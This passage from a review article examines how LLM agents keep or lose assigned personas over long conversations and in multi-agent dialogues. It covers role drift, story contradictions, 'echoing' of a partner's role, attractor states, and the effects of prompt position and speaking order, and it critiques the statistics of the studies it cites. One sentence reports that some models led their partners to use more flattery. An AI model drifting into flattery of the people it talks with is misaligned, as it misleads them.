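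GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its runs still free of conflict after 20 rounds. Across all six models, only 3.5% of the 600 runs reached 100 rounds without a conflict. Average run length ranged from 33 rounds for GPT-5.2 to fewer than three for Kimi-K2.5, which usually failed before the context could become long.

The share of surviving runs would shrink even if the risk of a contradiction were the same in every round, so a falling survival curve does not show that long contexts make contradictions more likely. For 42% of runs to survive 20 rounds, a constant risk would have to be about 4.2% per round, since 0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42. At that rate, with a limit of 100 rounds, runs would last about 23 rounds on average. GPT-5.2's runs lasted 33, so its risk per round must have been lower after round 20 than before, perhaps because the harder stories ended first. Whatever the reason, these figures are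 not evidence that GPT-5.2 became more likely to contradict itself as its stories grew longer.

When Ma and colleagues replaced the difficult player with a cooperative one, GPT-4o-mini's runs lasted 46 rounds on average instead of 22, and 19 of 100 reached the limit instead of three. Most runs still ended in a conflict, so pressure from the player was not the only cause.

Summarising earlier events helped GPT-4o-mini keep plot commitments but made it worse at responding to the player. With HiAgent, a memory system that condenses older material, it broke plot commitments in 4% of runs, down from 26%, but failed to respond properly to the player in 38%, up from 13%. The researchers suggest that the summaries lost the details of what the player had done.

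A human author who narrated the *Iron Man* story kept it free of conflict for 100 rounds. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 rounds on the same story, and none of the other five models lasted more than four. The human result comes from one person and one story, so it shows that the task is possible but not how well people usually do.

### A divergence that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift keeps accumulating. They measure it without questions or role-play ratings, by comparing the probabilities that two models give to the next token. The reference is GPT-4.1, which reads the original goal and the same conversation as the model under test. If q is the tested model's distribution in round t and p is the reference's, the divergence is

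Dₜ = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)], summed over all possible tokens y

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The researchers describe its course with a recurrence, a rule that gives each value from the one before:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change at the current level of divergence, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. To estimate g, they fit a straight line to the changes from one round to the next:

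Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b, which they call the equilibrium.

In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while a user asked for an increasingly informal style. For Llama-3.1-70B, the fitted values were a = 15.507 and b = −1.049, so the equilibrium divergence D* is about 14.8. If the divergence starts at 5, the expected change in the first round is 15.507 − 1.049 × 5 = 10.26, which takes it to 15.26. The expected change in the second round is 15.507 − 1.049 × 15.26 = −0.50, which brings it to 14.76, practically at the equilibrium.

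Such a fast return is suspicious because random variation alone could produce it. If each round's divergence were a random draw around a fixed average, unaffected by the round before, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one. The fitted b would then be close to −1, which is almost exactly what the researchers found for this model. The figures are good evidence that divergence did not climb steadily, but they are not evidence that anything was pulling it back.

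The rewriting task also lasted only eight rounds, whereas *Persistent Personas?* took its second measurement after about 11. The measure would also miss any drift that the reference and the tested model share, because both receive the same conversation. If both gradually became more informal in the same way, the divergence between them would not change.

Dongre and colleagues then restated the goal twice during the conversation, both in the rewriting task and in simulated customer service, where the tested model played a customer with a goal and a profile. The table gives the fitted equilibrium for rewriting and the average divergence for the customers.

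| Task | Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.39 | 17.57 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 14.79 | 15.71 |
| Customer | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 | 5.39 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 6.82 | 6.38 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 | 6.07 |

Reminders lowered the level in five of the six rows but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B in the rewriting task, although the paper describes the downward shift as consistent. The customers' divergence fell by 6% to 12%. A judge's ratings of how well the customers kept to their profile and goal improved more clearly, from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

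Some of the fitted equilibrium levels are doubtful. Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b, so the divergence settles only if b is between −2 and 0. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.444, so the divergence would swing above and below the fitted level of 17.57, moving 1.444 times as far from it each round. The GPT-4.1 row is also odd, because GPT-4.1 is the reference model. The paper's text puts GPT-4.1's divergence from itself below 0.05, but the table gives 1.81.

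### Characters that pass every interview

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found stable personas under harder conditions. They took 40 recent short stories and drama scripts, stopped each somewhat past the middle, and had a model play all the main characters from there. The characters talk to one another, so the experiment doesn't test length alone. But if a persona stays stable while the transcript grows and other characters speak, neither condition is sufficient to make it break down.

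The program puts each character's persona card, word for word, into every prompt for that character. The card describes the character's speech, values, relationships, private knowledge, memories and physical abilities, and gives rules for how the character behaves in particular situations. The card for Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter in a town short of water, is well over a thousand words long.

The researchers interviewed each character at five points during the replay, which lasted a median of 18 rounds. They asked two questions about the character's knowledge, two about relationships and five about traits, each in two wordings, and kept the answers out of the story. A judge scored the answers against the character's card from 0 to 100. All six models averaged between 87 and 96, and the median trend over a replay was zero. GPT-5.5 also played the stories without cards. At first it worked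 out who the characters were from the story so far, but its answers matched the cards less and less as the transcript grew.

Between 17% and 34% of characters, depending on the model, failed the study's test for whether the persona was present. To pass, a character needed high marks for traits and relationships in at least four of the five interviews, and could not reveal anything from another character's card in the first interview.

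High interview marks were also a poor guide to what the characters did. At 2,824 points where a character had made a consequential choice, the researchers removed the persona, kept the story so far, and had the model choose again. They classed each action by how forceful it was, from giving way to using threats, theft or deception. In about three quarters of cases, the model's choice without the persona was already one the card allowed. In just 7% to 18% of cases, the persona demonstrably produced a suitable action that the model would not otherwise have chosen. That range may be too low, because the story so far still reflected the persona.

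One character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral limit. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for traits, but when her card called for force she backed away, as the model did without the card. Across all the characters, the trait score correlated at best weakly with how often the persona changed a choice (−0.22 to +0.09). Zhang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the agents could still describe their personas late in the story, but much weaker evidence that the personas guided their actions.

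### Why the studies disagree

The five studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison of their scores.

| Study | What the model had to keep up | Length | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Personas?* | A fictional character | Over 100 rounds | Decline towards the default |
| Ding and colleagues | Its usual manner as an assistant | Up to 9,643 agent steps | Early shift, then little change |
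| Ma and colleagues | The facts and rules of a story | Up to 100 rounds | Few runs survive, but no sign of rising risk for the best model |
| Dongre and colleagues | Writing rules or a customer's goal | 8 rounds in the rewriting task | No steady rise |
| Zhang and colleagues | A story character | Median of 18 rounds | Interview marks stay level |

Length explains only part of the disagreement. The two studies that most clearly report stability are also the shortest, but the coding sessions were by far the longest and showed little further drift after the first steps.

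Of the possible influences on role consistency, the task has the best evidence, because three of the studies varied what the model read or responded to while keeping the model the same. Models drifted out of fictional characters faster when users wanted recipes and travel plans than when they asked about the character. Real coding sessions changed the assistant's manner more than filler of equal length did. A story ran twice as long when the player cooperated. A researcher who wants to predict whether Ruth the baker will stay in role may therefore learn more from what the town meeting discusses than from how many rounds it lasts.

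The results also depend on the measure. As in the ADHD experiments, direct questions can miss a change in behaviour, because an agent can look up the answers in its prompt but has to apply the persona without being asked about it when it writes a recipe or decides whether to use force. This doesn't fully explain the results, because even answers to direct questions about the character's life got worse in *Persistent Personas?*, while the knowledge scores in *ANIMASK* did not. The judge in *Persistent Personas?* also considered style, which may explain part of the difference.

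Newer models might be better at staying in character, but a recent release date does not guarantee it. The characters that faded ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and on open models with 4 to 49 billion parameters, while those that stayed consistent ran on models from 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. However, when Ding and colleagues added models in September 2026, GPT-6 had a drift gap of 0.01 and Claude Opus 5 had one of 1.20, the largest in the study.

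The wording of the persona is the least tested explanation. Both role-play studies supplied the persona again with every call, so that does not explain why the stable characters stayed stable. The stable characters' cards did contain detailed rules of behaviour, and a long card also takes up more of the context, which could matter if the model's attention to the persona weakens as the transcript grows. To separate wording from the other explanations, a researcher could run one model through the same hundred requests for recipes and travel plans twice, once with Sela's full card and once with a one-paragraph version. If the persona faded only with the short version, the wording would be the cause. If it faded at the same rate with both, the task, the measure, the model or the shorter replays would have to explain why the story characters stayed stable.

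## Experiments in which two agents talk to each other

When a second agent replaces the scripted partner, a slip by either agent enters the transcript. Both agents then read it on every later turn and may build on it.

### Early experiments

Researchers noticed one such failure, role-flipping, soon after they began to let models work in pairs. CAMEL, a 2023 system, produces dialogues in which one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. Its developers reported cases in which the two swapped places. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, looked for role-flipping in CAMEL's published dialogues, using signs such as needless apologies and praise. In one dialogue, an agent playing an accountant was supposed to give tasks to an agent playing an actor, but by the ninth message the accountant was promising to enter the expenses itself.

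Dialogues with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole collection. Das and colleagues suggest that agents find it harder to keep their roles as a conversation grows, but these averages do not establish that because, as with the interactive stories, a longer conversation offers more chances to fail even if the risk per message stays the same. The rarity of flips in the first six messages is better evidence that the risk rises. Flipping was also up to ten times as common for agents with some occupations as for those with others, and differences in average dialogue length did not explain this.

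A partner can also influence an agent without a long conversation. In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave copies of GPT-3.5 one of two opposite personas. "Creative" agents were extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and "analytical" agents were the reverse. Each agent wrote a personal story of about 800 words. A simple classifier that counted types of words, such as pronouns or expressions of positive emotion, identified the writer's persona 98.5% of the time. When each agent first read a story by an agent of the other type, its accuracy fell to 66.15%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The creative agents changed more, using more words for sadness and other negative emotions.

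Some of this convergence may come from subject matter, since an agent that has just read a sad story may write about sad events without becoming less extroverted. The agents also took a personality test, and the results did not show convergence. Creative agents' scores stayed stable. Analytical agents' scores moved towards the creative ones, but moved further when the agents had written alone. Without the solo condition, the researchers could easily have attributed this change to the partner instead of the writing task.

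Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, studied longer, two-way conversations. Two copies of a model discussed 36 personal themes, such as whom they would invite to dinner and what they would regret never having told someone, taken from a psychology experiment on closeness between strangers. After themes 12, 24 and 36, the agents filled in 14 questionnaires, which gave 40 scores for personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. The agents in the main comparison had no persona, so the comparison tested how stable the models' default behaviour was. The table shows how many of the 40 scores did not change by a statistically significant amount.

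| Model family | Small | Medium | Large | Size undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) | |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | | |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | | |
| GPT | | | | 7 (GPT-3.5), 5 (GPT-4o) |

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more. In each family the smallest model was the most stable, although the largest Llama drifted no more than the medium one. But the small models were stable partly because they often replied that they were an AI and had no experiences of the kind being discussed. Larger models invented memories and relationships, which stayed in the transcript as facts about the speaker and could affect later answers.

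The researchers then gave personas to GPT-4o and the largest Llama. GPT-4o kept 5 scores stable with no persona, 2 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas, and 6 with emotionally sensitive ones. Llama kept 7, 16 and 10 stable in the same conditions. However, the persona tests used ten conversations for each kind of persona instead of twenty, and a smaller sample makes a significant change harder to detect, so some of Llama's apparent gain in stability may come from the sample size. GPT-4o gained at most one stable score, so a persona evidently does not guarantee stability.

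### The echoing study

The agents in these early studies had no opposing interests. Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce gave their agents conflicting private goals. In the hotel setting, the customer agent wants a king-size bed and Wi-Fi, has a budget of $150 a night, and earns a point for every dollar it saves. The hotel's agent earns ten points for completing a booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit. The hotel's agent can look up rooms and make bookings, while the customer agent can save offers. Neither agent sees the other's instructions, scoring or tools, and either can end the conversation.

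Two other settings involved sales, one of cars and one of industrial supplies. A medical consultation served as a comparison that didn't involve money. The researchers tested 22 customer set-ups, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, and paired each with three sellers: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These 66 pairings produced more than 2,500 conversations, each limited to 12 turns per agent.

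In one conversation, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was trying to buy battery cells. The supplier's agent replied that its catalogue had no details of them. The buyer then wrote, "Great news—we can meet your requirements", and offered to supply 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. In a car sale, the buyer offered to include a backup camera and named a price of $35,000, as though it owned the car. The dealer's agent accepted.

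GPT-4o read each completed conversation, along with a description of both roles, and identified the first message that suited the partner's role better than the speaker's. Echoing occurred in about 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model, averaged over the three sales settings.

| Customer or patient model | Sales settings | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
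| GPT-4o | 58% cars, 25% hotels, 17% supplies | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | None |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% on average | None |

The low rates for Llama show that echoing does not simply decline as models become more capable. The echoing rates of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each varied by about 43 percentage points across the sales settings. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's authority helps keep the two roles apart in the consultations. But they note that echoing is harder to recognize there, because a patient can legitimately discuss test results with a doctor. Moreover, Llama-3.1-8B did worse as a patient than as a buyer.

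The researchers warn that their echoing rates may be too low, because three other model judges flagged between 38% and 46% of a sample in which GPT-4o flagged 28%. Their own human review does not support this concern. The reviewers rejected about 13% of the conversations GPT-4o had flagged and, judging by the published figures, found echoing in about 4% of those it had passed. With these error rates, a flagged share of 28% corresponds to a true share of about 27% (0.28 × 0.87 + 0.72 × 0.04). The other judges probably flagged too many conversations, at least by the reviewers' standard.

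About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction or consultation, so checking only for completion would have missed the echoing. The judge did not read the conversations that failed, so the study can't show whether echoing makes failure more likely. The value of the deals varied widely within a single set-up, but the researchers do not report whether agents that echoed got worse deals.

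### When echoing begins

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, and conversations that contained it lasted 9.6 turns. The risk of echoing also rose with the turn number, which Shekkizhar and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that the model attends less to its role as the context grows.

The stage of the deal may also explain why some agents start to echo the other agent late in a conversation. An agent that begins to echo four-fifths of the way through is often confirming a purchase, which is when a sales assistant thanks the customer and asks whether there is anything else. In one hotel booking, after the agents had agreed on $140 and the hotel had confirmed the reservation, the customer agent repeated the confirmation almost word for word and said it looked forward to welcoming the guest. The customer agent had clearly lost its role, but this did the customer no harm because the deal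 was already settled.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed least often but earliest, on average at around turns 3 and 4. These averages rest on few cases, but echoing that early does not fit an explanation based on long contexts.

Extra reasoning helped little. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and the rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the reasoning the researchers could inspect, agents rarely checked whether a message suited their role.

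### Why customers lose their role more often

In all three sales settings, the customer agent did most of the echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to training, which mostly teaches models to provide a service rather than receive one. Their design cannot isolate that cause, because the customers and sellers were not the same models. They chose three sellers that rarely echoed, while the customers included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which echoed most. A fair comparison would put each model in both roles.

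*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the training explanation. Jeong and colleagues had a model comment on the same real chatbot conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They used the difference in the model's average internal activity to measure how strongly it was playing the user's role. This measure was higher in simulated users that resembled real ones, and it fell over the course of a simulated conversation. A customer agent might therefore drift back towards an assistant's manner even if its partner did not influence it. Jeong and colleagues did not test for echoing, so this remains a hypothesis.

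The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The hotel prompt calls the customer "a customer agent", which sounds like someone in customer service, and tells it to book a room "on behalf of a human". Two-agent programs also usually label the partner's messages "user", the label normally given to requests from a chat model's client. One customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that "the user wants me to book a hotel room", although the only other participant was the hotel's agent. Mistaking the hotel for the client would explain a line such as "I've saved that offer for you".

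### Prompts, reminders and a stated role

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to prevent echoing with three versions of the prompt. The minimal version only assigns the role. The second also tells the agent to act like someone who needs a room and wants good value. The most explicit adds that the agent represents only the customer's interests and is not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across the three versions, and results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

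The researchers conclude that prompting can reduce echoing but not eliminate it. That may be right, but even their most explicit prompt is ambiguous, because it describes the agent as booking a room "for yourself" while keeping the line about booking on behalf of a human. A prompt that clearly stated who was speaking to whom might have worked better.

They also tried an identity refresh. Every few turns, the program added the agent's role description to the end of the agent's latest message in the history, under a heading about "internal reassertion". Some agents copied the heading and description into their public messages. One customer agent asked whether there was anything else it could help with, then added, "You are a customer agent." The agent had lost its role before the reminder arrived, and the reminder did not correct the mistake. Because the program put the reminder inside the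 agent's own message, this failure does not show that reminders in a system prompt would also fail.

The most successful remedy required each agent to fill in two fields, one with a short statement of its role and one with its message. The program passed only the message to the partner. This reduced echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested, possibly because the model has to state its role immediately before writing its message. The researchers left out Gemini 2.5, which had trouble combining this format with tools. The 9% therefore can't be compared with the average for all models, which includes Gemini 2.5, the model that echoed most.

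### A new test in 2026

Luo and Laban tested for echoing in conversations between a client with a personal problem and a responder such as an adviser. They used every pairing of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Two trained people checked 50 conversations from each pairing for echoing. The table shows how often they found it when the program supplied the conversation history in the ordinary way.

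| Client model | GPT-4o-mini as responder | DeepSeek-V3.2 as responder | Qwen-Plus as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

Echoing therefore also occurs outside sales negotiations and with more than one team's prompts. The rate depended on both the client model and the responder model. With DeepSeek as the client, for instance, the rate was more than three times as high when the responder was also DeepSeek as when it was GPT-4o-mini.

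The annotators found no echoing when the program used an egocentric history, which marks past lines as the agent's own or its partner's. A model judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of these conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues used a different judge with more detailed instructions, so these false alarm rates do not apply directly to their results. But they are a reason for caution about small differences between low rates, such as those for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

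The responder also affected how recognizable the client's persona was, even with the improved history. Luo and Laban matched each conversation to the other conversation with the most similar client lines, then checked whether both clients had the same persona. When GPT-4o-mini was the client, the match was correct 96% of the time with a GPT-4o-mini responder, but only 50% of the time with a DeepSeek responder. The other two client models scored at least 92% with every responder.

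Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. The echoing study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which all date from 2025, so its rates should not be applied to their successors.

### Where unsupervised pairs end up

An agent might move towards its partner, or both might move towards a style that neither persona calls for. To distinguish these cases, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) compared models talking to themselves with models talking to one another. Pairs of agents with the same kind of instructions debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing in favour and the other against. The researchers turned each message into a vector and used the final messages to see where the debates ended.

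When a model debated itself, its messages drifted towards a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call the region where these conversations end an attractor, meaning a state that a system tends to settle into. The drift also occurred when neither agent had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

One of their statistics is weaker evidence than it seems. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and treat a result above 1 as a sign that the models end in separate regions. But this ratio cannot be below 1, because the squared distance already includes the spread. Two groups of endpoints with equal spread would score 2 even if they overlapped completely. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and only Gemini Flash scored far above 2. The repeated runs and a later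 test with newer models are more convincing. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that conversations ended in clusters specific to each model, though some clusters overlapped.

To measure a partner's influence, let s_A be the endpoint when model A debates itself, s_B the endpoint when model B debates itself, and m the endpoint of A when it debates B. The pull of B on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

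α is the fraction of the distance that A's endpoint shifts from where A would have ended alone towards B's usual endpoint, so 0 means no shift and 1 means A ends where B usually does. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average α, at 0.665, and Claude Haiku the lowest, at 0.266.

These figures probably overstate the partner's influence, because the formula uses s_A both as the starting point and to define the partner's direction. If A's debate with itself happened to end unusually far from B's endpoint, a second debate would probably end nearer to B whoever A's partner was, and the formula would count the difference as pull. This problem also affects comparisons between the two models in a pair, but less. Claude Haiku pulled every partner more than the partner pulled it. The difference was about 0.5 with GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 with Qwen 3.5.

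In a model judge's ratings, Claude Haiku often commented on the debate itself, and its partners did so more than when they debated copies of themselves. The ratings also showed that Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 led their partners to use more flattery. An agent can therefore pick up a partner's habits without taking over its role, and a judge looking only for echoing would miss this.

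The agents also rated their own position after every turn. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to become more neutral whichever side they had to defend. Some GPT agents instructed to oppose a proposal came to support it, while Grok kept a strong position. Two Grok agents could write similarly and still disagree.

Pairs with no set topic or opposing sides can end up much further from ordinary conversation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking freely usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual or symbolic messages with very few words. According to Ko and Geiping, this happened in more than 90% of such conversations. They discuss one possible mechanism, in which each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other, so a small bias grows over many turns.

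In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, models from four companies (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) all reached this "spiritual bliss" before their conversations were half over and stayed in it. This suggests that two copies of a model in a simulation can reinforce a default they share, as well as copy each other's personas. Two villagers in a simulated town may gradually become grateful and poetic this way even if neither has converted the other.

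### Length and the partner's influence

As a conversation between two agents gets longer, the partner's influence also grows, as it did in the Mill Street meeting. In a hotel booking, the task also gets closer to completion. If echoing becomes more common in later turns, that alone does not show whether the cause is length, the partner's influence or progress on the task. The same problem affects the results on role-flipping and the 36 personal themes, as well as a self-chat experiment by Li and colleagues (2024), in which Llama-2-70B drifted within eight rounds.

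Ko and Geiping changed the partner while keeping the number of turns the same, which provides better evidence of the partner's influence. But this method does not measure the effect of length, and the contexts may still differ in length because one model may write longer messages than another.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the hotel agent's language from the effect of transcript length by stopping a hotel conversation just before the customer agent's eighth turn and editing copies of the transcript. One copy would replace the hotel's messages with plain notices that have the same prices and the same number of tokens. Another would keep the hotel's offers word for word but cut the small talk until the transcript was half as long. The customer agent would then write its next message many times from the original and each edited copy. If echoing became rarer with the plain notices,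 the hotel's language would be at least partly responsible. If it became rarer with the shortened transcript, length would be the more likely cause. The stage of the deal could not explain either difference, because it would be the same in every version.

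## Experiments that change the order of the prompt or of the speakers

An experimenter can also rearrange a prompt without changing its words, or change which agent speaks first. In a simulated meeting, the experimenter can move the persona description earlier or later in the context, or list the other agents' messages in a different order. The prompt's length and content stay the same, so any difference in the reply comes from position. Changing the first speaker has wider effects, because every later agent then replies to something different.

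### Where an instruction sits in the context

In the best-known experiment on position, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well models find an item in a long input. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) recounts that accuracy was highest when the item was at the very beginning or end and noticeably lower when it was in the middle, even for models built for long contexts. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle". If it applied to personas, Ruth would probably keep hers, because it is at the top of her prompt, but she would be more likely to overlook what Omar said halfway through the meeting.

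A later paper, *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), found that models did worse with material in the middle of the input when the input filled up to half of the context window. With longer inputs, the advantage of material at the beginning faded, and models did better with material closer to the end. A ten-agent meeting that adds 1,000 tokens a round would pass the halfway point of a 65,536-token window in its 33rd round. From then on, the top of the prompt might be a poor place for a persona. But these tests measured how well models find and use facts, not how well they stay in character.

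The bias also differs between models. According to the review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning and others the end, the pattern shifts with length and task, and the effect can be marginal in practical document search. The review cites work that attributes the pattern largely to training, whereas Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives it mathematically from the architecture of an untrained model. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the earliest text feeds into everything that follows, while the last token has a direct route to the output. Both explanations may be partly right, since Chowdhury calculates influence before training and leaves open whether training can overcome the bias. Because the bias varies, researchers have to test whether a particular model neglects the middle.

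### Repeating instructions at the end of the prompt

If text at the end of the prompt strongly influences the model, a simple remedy is to repeat the instruction there. Kutomanov reports that this restores compliance to 90–100% in many cases. The figure comes from an earlier experiment, not from Kutomanov's own measurements, which test how many word-replacement rules GPT-4o mini can follow at once.

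In the earlier experiment, Mittal (2026, *Did You Forget What I Asked?*) gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, such as ending the answer with an exact phrase, and then added a second task. The models followed the rule in 86–89% of answers without the second task and in 67–88% with it. With a reminder, they followed it in 90–100%.

The reminder was only a closing sentence that asked the model to follow all the formatting instructions above, and it did not repeat the rule. Mittal put the rule itself at the top of the prompt, under a heading in capital letters. The new template also left out the original writing task, so the model had one task instead of two. This may be why compliance was usually higher with the reminder than it had been before Mittal added any task. The main comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the closing sentence.

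*MMMT-IF* (2024) is better evidence because it repeats the instructions themselves. In its dialogues about images, the user adds rules for the form of the answers during the conversation, and each rule applies until the end. The share of rules that three 2024 models followed fell from 0.81 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 20. Appending all the rules to the end of the context raised the share by 22.3 percentage points on average. The models could therefore follow many of the rules they had been breaking, once they no longer had to find them in the dialogue.

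Repeating an instruction does not always help. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) tested an identically worded rule in different parts of a technical document. Moving the rule raised compliance from 23% to 42%, but stating it in both places led to lower compliance than stating it only in the better one. Only one of the two systems tested responded to placement, so the result does not establish a general rule. None of these experiments tests scheduled reminders during a conversation, which are a separate remedy.

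### Moving the persona itself

Few studies appear to have directly tested the effect of moving a persona description within a prompt. Researchers usually choose one position and keep it. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), each persona lists 31 attributes of a real survey respondent in a fixed order, with the 21 personal values last, just before the question. The paper lists this as a limitation because the position of the values may have increased their influence on the answers.

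The order of traits within a persona could matter for the same reason. In an experiment Kutomanov describes, Li and colleagues gave models a list of words to include in a text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more often used words from early in the list, and two small Llama models more often used the later ones. A persona that lists Ruth's bluntness first and her vans last might therefore produce a different Ruth from one that reverses them, and the difference could depend on the model.

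A direct test could use one fixed transcript of the Mill Street meeting. The researcher would put Ruth's persona at the top, in the middle or just before her turn, and have the model write her next message many times from each version. The persona should have the same label (system or user) in all three versions, so that only its position changes. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared 160 writing rules in the system prompt with the same rules in the user's message. The rules came before the writing task in both cases, so the comparison mainly tested the label. With the rules in the user's message, compliance was 6.6 points higher for Claude Haiku and 8.7 points lower for Gemini Flash, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

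### The order in which an agent reads the others

When all agents write at the same time, the program still has to list their messages in some order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten copies of a model answer a reasoning question independently, then read one another's answers and reply again. Putting the correct answers at the end of the list raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4% to 81.8%. GPT-4o-mini gained 3.2 points, and Qwen-plus did not improve.

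In a larger test with 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers, the outcome still depended on which group came last. The researchers also found no significant difference in accuracy between a fixed order and a random one. This does not rule out an effect of order, because neither arrangement sorted the answers by correctness. Correct answers could come early or late in both, so any advantage of position would tend to average out.

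In other settings, the first position in the list has the advantage. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), agents rated one another's answers, and the agent in the first slot received scores 0.39 points higher when the order was fixed than when it was shuffled. According to the paper, this does not establish a general effect of position.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three agents. Moving an agent's own previous answer from after its partners' answers to before them changed the odds of choosing one answer over the other by only about 2–3% in the three models tested. Labelling a partner's answer as the agent's own, without changing the text, multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by between 2.1 and 3.7.

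These results may differ from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' because the lists differ in length, since position could matter more among ten or eighty answers than among three. Batra and colleagues also did not reorder the partners' answers relative to each other. Their results suggest that in a small simulation, labels are a bigger concern than message order. Luo and Laban's success in preventing echoing with clearer labels is consistent with this.

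### Who speaks first

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tested a Republican agent, a Democrat agent and a neutral American agent in all six speaking orders. The agents gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and made closing statements. A model judge rated each message from 1 to 7 on how strongly it agreed with a statement about the topic.

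Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes on three of the four topics: abortion, climate change and gun violence. The effect appeared mainly in the opening statements and first rounds. All three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. The paper gives no effect sizes, so a small difference could have remained.

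For their other experiments, Bandaru and colleagues settled on having the neutral agent speak first, then the Republican, then the Democrat. This kept either partisan from opening the debate, but it also meant the Democrat spoke last in every round. The order may partly explain their finding that Republican agents drifted towards the left.

In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), the order affected the final result. Each team had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, and no agent had a persona in this part of the study. The agents answered multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds, and the majority in the last round decided the group's answer. To measure influence, the researchers used questions that the strong and weak models answered differently when working alone, and for which the group chose one of those two answers.

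| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Group adopts the strong agent's answer | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Group is correct | 68.78% | 66.43% |

In all 40 combinations of team and question set, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first than when it did not. This difference ranged from almost nothing to 59 points, and was smaller when the strong model was much better than the weak one.

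Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but the strong agent may be conforming to a majority. When it speaks last, it has already read two answers from copies of the same model, and those answers often agree. Placing the strong agent in the middle, where it would have read only one other answer, would help to separate the two explanations.

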